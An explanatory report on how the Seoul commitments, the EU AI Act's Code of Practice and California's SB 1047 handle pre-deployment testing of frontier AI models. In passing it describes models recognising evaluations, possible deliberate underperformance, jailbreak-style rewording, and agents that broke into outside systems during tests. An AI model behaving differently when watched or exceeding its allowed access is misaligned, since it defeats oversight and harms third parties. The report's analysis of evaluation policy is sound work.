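# How lawmakers have weighed pre-deployment evaluation in AI legislation

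## Pre-deployment evaluation and the Seoul commitments of 2024

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its release to learn what harm it could do and whether its safeguards work. The severe harms at issue are help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. The developer usually does most of the testing. Some developers also give early access to outside bodies such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, or the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

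Since 2024, governments have tried to write pre-deployment evaluation into pledges and then into law. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The EU has its AI Act and a Code of Practice from 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The legislature then passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. These texts differ over who must test, what a result permits or forbids, who checks it, and what else counts as evidence that a model is safe.

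### What the tests can show

Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous. The easiest to run is a set of questions, say on laboratory work, with human experts' answers for comparison. An uplift trial measures the danger more directly. Some novices attempt a task with the model's help while others use ordinary tools, and the difference between the groups' results is the "uplift". According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

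In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, for instance by rewording a request until the model stops refusing it. Testers often use red-teaming to measure how well a model's safeguards hold. Safeguard tests can produce a numerical result, such as the one used in xAI's policy, which allows release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. This result doesn't measure how much the model knows, because the model may refuse questions it could answer. Someone testing for capability would therefore want a version of the model without refusals.

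Capability tests can show that a model has an ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. If a model fails to walk novices through a dangerous procedure, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor prompts, given it too few tools or run out of time. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and METR found that only seven of the twelve company policies it compared included an intention to do it.

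Even a competent test can be inconclusive. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities because it had too few hard tasks (METR, 2026). METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Outside testers often depend on the developer in this way. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR again worked through an API (a channel for sending queries to the model) with some company information, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it (METR, 2026).

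Evaluations could also miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly tell test settings from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In December 2026 the British institute AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion, and the finding may not apply to other kinds of test, such as biology tests. Still, good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave once people are using it.

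A hypothetical example will make the four regimes easier to compare. In it, a developer tests its new model and finds that it gives novices no significant help towards a biological weapon. An outside body then tests the model for two weeks with limited access and finds the same. These results are modestly reassuring, but neither team examined what a trained biologist could do with the model. Nor can either team rule out that a longer test would have given a different result, or that the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

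### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA) joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last additions in February 2025.

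The Seoul commitments are company pledges to governments, not law, so no regulator enforces them or fines companies for breaching them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued at the time that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The pledges still mattered to legislators. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, later presented that bill as codifying what companies had already pledged.

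The pledges apply to "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. The EU and California instead use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a law applies to a model. Developers can count operations before testing a model, so the threshold is a convenient way to decide whom a law covers. But it is a poor guide to danger, since a well-trained small model can outperform an older and larger one. The Seoul definition, however, leaves more room for argument. In 2025, for example, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the ground that it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

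AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. Under the first, companies assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", and the external evaluators may include independent third parties and the company's home government.

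Under the Seoul commitments, a company must assess risk before release, but it chooses the tests and can decide that no outside test is appropriate. The EU's Code of Practice is more precise about when a developer needs outside testers. The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices that includes internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats, but the list doesn't specify how much red-teaming to do.

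Under Paragraph II, each company sets the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose that threshold, and checks whether a model has reached it or is getting close. Home governments may give input "as appropriate". According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds the day after the companies signed. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The companies did not wait for these shared thresholds, and each wrote its own.

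The companies' thresholds are hard to compare. In the policies that METR compared in December 2025, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. It reaches Anthropic's nearest equivalent if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind's threshold is whether the model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", relative to a world without generative AI.

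The strongest promise, in paragraph IV, is that companies will develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk there. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described this as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". Her description is roughly right but makes the rule sound more automatic than it is, because a company can still release a model with a dangerous ability if it judges its safeguards good enough. The decision depends on the company's own estimate of the remaining risk, and test results are one input to that estimate.

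In the last two paragraphs, companies agree to tell the public how they carry out the other commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agree to share fuller information with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Finally, they agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks, so a company that used no outside testers could meet this commitment by saying so.

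### How far the companies kept their word

The only commitment with a deadline was to publish a safety framework, a written policy on testing for severe risks and acting on the results, by the AI summit in France in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published any framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR did not count either company among the twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories were among those that had not met the commitment.

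Some published frameworks omit parts of what the companies promised in Seoul. METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Fewer than half of the signatories had therefore set out in writing when they would withhold a model. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks had neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment.

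Some of those conditions also depend on the company's own judgment. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release and may accept whatever risk remains. Google DeepMind's framework allows release if, for example, the company judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an "appropriate level". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low marks. They acknowledged that low marks may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. More seriously, they found that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them.

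In 2026 companies weakened their strongest promise, to pause on their own if they approached their red lines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all watered down or voided such pledges, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute is an advocacy group with firm views on the subject, and its grades are the judgements of a seven-member panel. The index traces Anthropic's retreat to version 3.0 of the company's policy, dated February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by November.

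The same index faults xAI for having no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a release decision, although METR had counted xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework, and the institute told Mistral to publish a full one.

It is unclear whether these revisions break the Seoul pledges. The text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they publicly explain the changes. But the companies also promised not to deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain, with no exception for what rivals do. A pause that depends on competitors is hard to reconcile with that promise.

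The best-known complaint of a breach concerned Google's public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported critics' charge that Google had broken its public promises. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release, and a longer report only in late June.

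In August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (PauseAI, 2025). They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and cited paragraph VIII, the commitment to explain how outsiders take part. The signatories objected that the first model card gave no substantive detail on external evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as AISI had tested the model. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers.

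Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul commitments. Its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", a spokesperson told Nolan, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google did not say in this reply when those checks took place, but it told Time magazine that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release.

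The parliamentarians seem to have the better case on paragraph VIII, because a company that will not say whether a government tested its model has not explained how outsiders take part. Google has more of a defence on testing before release. The text leaves external evaluation to the company's judgement and never defines "deploying", so Google could treat an experimental release as falling short of deployment, and nobody had the authority to settle the point.

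### The invented result under the pledges

The developer in the invented case assessed the risk before release, as the Seoul commitments required, and also chose to bring in an outside body. It would next compare the result with its own threshold. If that threshold concerns help to novices, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2025, the model falls below it and the developer can release the model without special safeguards against biological misuse.

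However, whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. A model that gives novices no significant help beyond what they can do today with older chatbots may still give them a good deal of help compared with the tools of 2021. Several policies also set a threshold for experts. Microsoft's, for instance, rates a model as high risk if it gives a PhD-level specialist meaningful uplift towards a novel threat. Tests on novices do not measure this, so a developer with such a policy would need to do more testing before it could call the model safe by its own rules.

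The commitments set no standard of evidence. The developer decides how much weight to give two weeks of limited access, and no outsider has to agree that the tests were hard enough or that the model did not recognise them as tests. The developer should tell the public that an outside body took part, but it may withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive. If the tests had instead found that the model gave significant help, the developer could still release it after judging its own safeguards sufficient. The commitments would not give any government the power to stop the release if that judgment were wrong.

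## The EU AI Act and its 2025 Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act is brief about how to evaluate a model, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

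### A duty to test, but no pass mark

The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

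The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that these rules would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested that the Commission update the threshold, also consider measures of capability, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

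*Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires developers to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Article 55 doesn't require the tests to come before release, or outsiders to run any of them. Recital 114 calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Read literally, the "or" lets a developer do all the testing itself. Recitals also guide how a law is interpreted but don't create duties of their own.

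The Act requires developers to test a model but doesn't require any particular result. It sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell, and developers don't need the Commission's approval before release. A bad result still matters legally because it alerts the developer to a risk that the developer has a duty to mitigate.

The Commission can also test models itself. Under *Article 92*, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may do so if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Depending on what it finds, the Commission can ask for safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect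 AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Article 92 does not require developers to delay a release until the Commission has tested the model.

Developers who sign the Code may rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55 until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Those who don't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Signing is a more predictable way to comply, though it doesn't exempt developers from the Act.

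### From risk to release

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework and then fully assesses each new model before release. It starts by identifying risks, four of which are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory adds any other systemic risks it finds and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

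The company then analyses each risk, using evaluations as only part of the evidence. It also gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for instance from research literature, past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. It works out the steps by which the model could contribute to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or a word such as "moderate". Because the company has to combine all this evidence, a low score on a biology test can't settle the question alone.

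Next, the company compares the risk with acceptance criteria that it has set in advance. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The tiers resemble the thresholds companies wrote after Seoul, and companies still set them themselves, but a signatory must now justify its criteria to a regulator and apply them with a safety margin. The margin must allow for testers failing to draw out an ability, the model improving after the tests, or users getting round the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

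The company may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as withholding or restricting the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This is the closest the Code comes to a requirement to pass, and the company both writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance, and that nobody requires companies to report choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions they made. The second objection seems a little too strong for signatories, who must describe how they decided to proceed and keep records of key decisions, though they could do both without explaining why they ended a test when they did.

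Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. It also contains all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, a description of how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can use those samples to check, for example, whether a model scored low because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer.

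The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim version. The interim version must give the reasons for proceeding but need not include the full test results, so the regulator may first see those about three weeks after the model's release. The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. California's SB 53 relies much more on publication.

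### What makes an evaluation good enough

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Code requires evaluations to be accurate within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Its examples of how to show this include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and a record of how the test setting differs from real use.

The Code's rules on elicitation require more than many companies had promised in their own policies. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model's abilities and to reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. They must also put at least as much skill into drawing out those abilities as the people who might misuse the model could. If a plausible attacker could retrain the model or connect it to laboratory software, testing it with a few typed questions would not be enough.

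Evaluators need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. They could show this by holding a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method or having worked in the field for three years. Evaluators also need adequate computing power, engineering support and access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. This is not a minimum, but the AI Office can compare shorter tests with it.

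### When outsiders must test

The Code's first draft, from November 2024, had signatories promise sufficient independent expert testing before deployment but did not say how much was sufficient. The final text is firmer about when independent testing is required. Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own staff, unless one of two exemptions applies.

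The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make it materially riskier. This spares companies from paying outsiders to repeat much the same tests on a minor variant.

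The exemption's weak point is the choice of reference model. A model already on the market when the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exemption should be of little use for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors, the case in which outside testing matters most.

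The second exemption applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It must also account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The lack of an outside test should therefore make release harder to justify, but the company decides how much harder, although it must explain its use of the exemption in the Model Report.

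*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out reasons for and against giving outsiders more access. Outsiders bring different methods and can find dangerous abilities that the developer missed. Governments and customers also have more reason to believe a result if the developer couldn't pick only its most flattering test runs.

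However, an outside evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways to bypass the safeguards, and one that works for several companies could pass know-how between them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and a long test may delay a release. The paper argues that companies can probably manage these problems with confidentiality agreements, controlled interfaces and other methods that auditors use in other industries. That is plausible for leaks, but these methods don't help much with delays.

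A company could also object on legal grounds that the Code goes further than the Act, since Recital 114 mentions internal *or* external testing while the Code generally requires both. The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from October 2026, traces the role of outside evaluators to Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate risks, although Article 55 doesn't mention them. A developer that hasn't signed the Code has more reason to contest this reading than one that has.

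### How much access is enough

The quality of an outside test is limited by the access evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often get days rather than weeks, and that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They criticize the Code for requiring "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The Code's main requirement is for "adequate" access, with deeper technical access "as appropriate", but neither term specifies what a company must provide. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

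To make this more concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, one for each of those standards:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities behind its words | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
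| AL3 | Examine the model's internal workings fully and retrain it | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test result |

These levels would let a company state what it gave its evaluators in terms that others could compare, but they don't settle which level a particular model needs. A developer might choose AL1 because it believes a new model poses little risk, when the test is partly meant to check that belief. The Code's lighter tests during development could help with a first estimate, but the company runs those too. The researchers also matched the levels to the Code using their own interpretation, which doesn't bind the AI Office.

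The AI Office has begun by working out who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission says evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Financial independence may be the hardest criterion to apply if developers pay for the tests, and the experts suggested changes to how the office would score it.

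### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one relevant to pre-deployment evaluation. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission in some other way that it meets them.

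The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. She didn't name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that a company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

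These powers faced their first serious test when evaluations went wrong. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google later disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic reported similar incidents (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

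It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a doubt Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. A developer could rely on the definition and the Commission on Article 55, at least until a court decides between them.

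In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

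So far, the Commission has mostly asked for documents. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that this is not enough, because the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, such as those about evaluation results. Article 92 already gives the EU the legal power to do this, but it may lack the staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit.

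### The invented result under the Code

In the invented case, a developer and an outside body both found that a model gave novices no significant help towards a biological weapon. A developer that had signed the Code would have to assess biological weapons, which are among the four compulsory risks. The Code's description of this risk covers both making an attack easier for newcomers and increasing the harm an attacker could do. Helping a trained biologist falls mainly under the second, and neither team tested for it. The developer would need to run such a test or have other good evidence about the risk, even if its own policy had no threshold for experts.

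The outside test also looks weak because access was limited and it lasted only two weeks, or ten business days, half the period the Code gives as an example. If the outside body never had a version of the model without refusals, its result may show only that the model refused to help. Even if the developer argued that the Code sets no minimum and that its own staff had longer, it would still have to show that the evaluators had adequate time and access, and that both teams had tried to stop the model from recognising the tests and underperforming.

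If the result falls below the developer's tier for biological risk, the developer must ask whether it would stay there once the safety margin allows for the short test, the missing experts and the possibility that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. A cautious company would extend the testing before answering, but a less cautious one could decide that its margin already covers these doubts and release the model.

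The AI Office would then receive a report describing the tests and the access the outside body had. The Office could question the developer, test the model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its recall, but people would probably be using it by then. The developer could have skipped the outside test if the model were no more capable than an accepted reference model and no riskier in other ways.

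If the tests had found that the model gave significant help, the developer could not have released it based on its refusals alone. The developer would first have had to test those safeguards against people trying to defeat them, and then determine that the remaining risk met its own criteria with the safety margin included.

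## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause mass casualties or comparable disasters. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate passed it the next day, by 29 votes to 9, as Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

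The legislature repeatedly amended the bill, reducing what a developer would gain from a reassuring test. In March, a good enough result would have exempted the developer from most of the bill's duties, but by August it would have been only one piece of evidence that the developer had taken care.

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and from June that computing also had to cost over $100 million. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. As far as anyone knew, the bill would not have covered any existing model.

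### March: a clean test lifts most duties

A "positive safety determination" was central to the bill's text of 20 March. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, a developer could make this determination if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model, including fine-tuning (further training on new data) by outside experts trying to bring out a dangerous ability.

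The bill gave developers two chances to make the determination. Before training a model, they had to decide whether they could already make it and, if so, certify it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If they couldn't, they could still train the model under safeguards, including cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down, and a written "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. After training, they had to test the model and see whether the results now supported the determination. If so, they had to send the state their methods and results, but could do so up to 30 days after release.

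A developer whose model did not pass could still have released it with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, or comparably grave harm. The developer would also have had to certify its compliance every year, unlike a developer with a positive determination.

A clean test result was valuable to a developer, and the bill offered some protection if that result turned out to be wrong. A good-faith error didn't count as a violation if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. This protection didn't cover a developer that overlooked a foreseeable weakness in its testing, including one that another developer of a comparable model had already identified. Developers would therefore have had a legal reason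 to keep track of failures in each other's testing.

### The catch-22

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that no developer could ever make the determination. The coalition wrote that the bill left developers in a "perpetual catch-22" by requiring the determination before training, when a developer can test a model only after training it.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied, correctly, that the coalition had misread the text. The bill required a developer to decide *whether it could* make the determination before training, and the committee expected that most developers could not. Those developers would then train under safeguards and test afterwards.

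Still, as the coalition had noticed, a determination about an untrained model is odd, because it is hard to see what it could be based on. A marked-up print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows that amendments in April renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and allowed developers to consider it before training instead of requiring them to. The California Legislature's text of 5 June let a developer claim the exemption in advance if the model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable in general, than a model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had an exemption. The EU Code has a similar exemption for models no riskier than a reference model, but it lets developers run the benchmarks on a finished model, while a Californian developer would have had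 to forecast the scores.

The Chamber repeated its argument against the renamed exemption, and this time it persuaded the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quoted the argument in June and removed the exemption. In explaining why, the committee did not mention that a model could also qualify after training, when it could be tested. It also argued, more convincingly, that the bill assumed all models above the compute threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

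Abolishing the exemption had a drawback that the analysis didn't discuss. Developers whose models passed testing would have the same duties as developers whose models failed. They would therefore have less incentive to test thoroughly, but also less incentive to use a test too weak to find anything.

### June: reasonable assurance

The text of 5 June had already softened the standard of proof. Developers now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked a hazardous capability, where previously they had to "reasonably exclude" one. The text specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), opponents continued to misstate how confident developers had to be.

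After the committee removed the exemption, reasonable assurance became the standard for the safety and security protocol. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the amended bill to 20 June, two days after the hearing. It required the developer, before training, to name specific tests and the results that would give reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to describe the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them and explain how they allowed for later modifications of the model. Developers would therefore have chosen their own standard of evidence, but they would have had to commit to it before knowing how the model would score.

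Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. In earlier versions, developers had to "refrain" from such a release. The Senate committee read that word as a prohibition, but the Assembly committee consulted a dictionary and worried that it might only require a company to try its best. The June text removed the ambiguity by using "shall not" instead.

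From 2028, releasing a model would also have required a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had met the bill's requirements, but would not necessarily have tested the model. Even so, this version of SB 1047 came closest to requiring outside permission for a release, though that permission would have come from a private auditor rather than the state.

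### August: reasonable care

In July Anthropic wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form and proposed substantial changes. Wiener announced amendments on 15 August, which the advocacy groups sponsoring the bill summarised in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments appeared in the bill on 19 August, and further changes followed on 22 August.

The most important change for testing replaced "reasonable assurance", which concerns what a developer can show about its model, with "reasonable care", which concerns how the developer behaved. Californian law already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so courts would have been familiar with the idea. The final text also listed considerations for them that were "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how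 it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

The final text sent to the governor still required the protocol to include a testing procedure, but the developer no longer had to specify in advance which results would be good enough. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure, and keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years.

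The bill kept its ban on release. Because the ban depended on the model's risk rather than the developer's care, even a careful developer could in principle have broken it.

The amendments required outside checks earlier but weakened them. Developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, two years sooner than in the June version, but would no longer have needed a certificate before release. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, and the developer would have published a redacted copy of the audit report. Within 30 days of a release, a senior officer would have sent the attorney general a signed statement describing the assessment's outcome. The bill no longer included the Frontier Model Division, and it gave no state body the job of testing or approving models.

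The attorney general could have sued over any violation and sought a court order against the developer. Civil penalties for breaking the testing and release rules would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation (about $10 million for the cheapest model covered) and 30% for later ones.

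### Whether the science was ready

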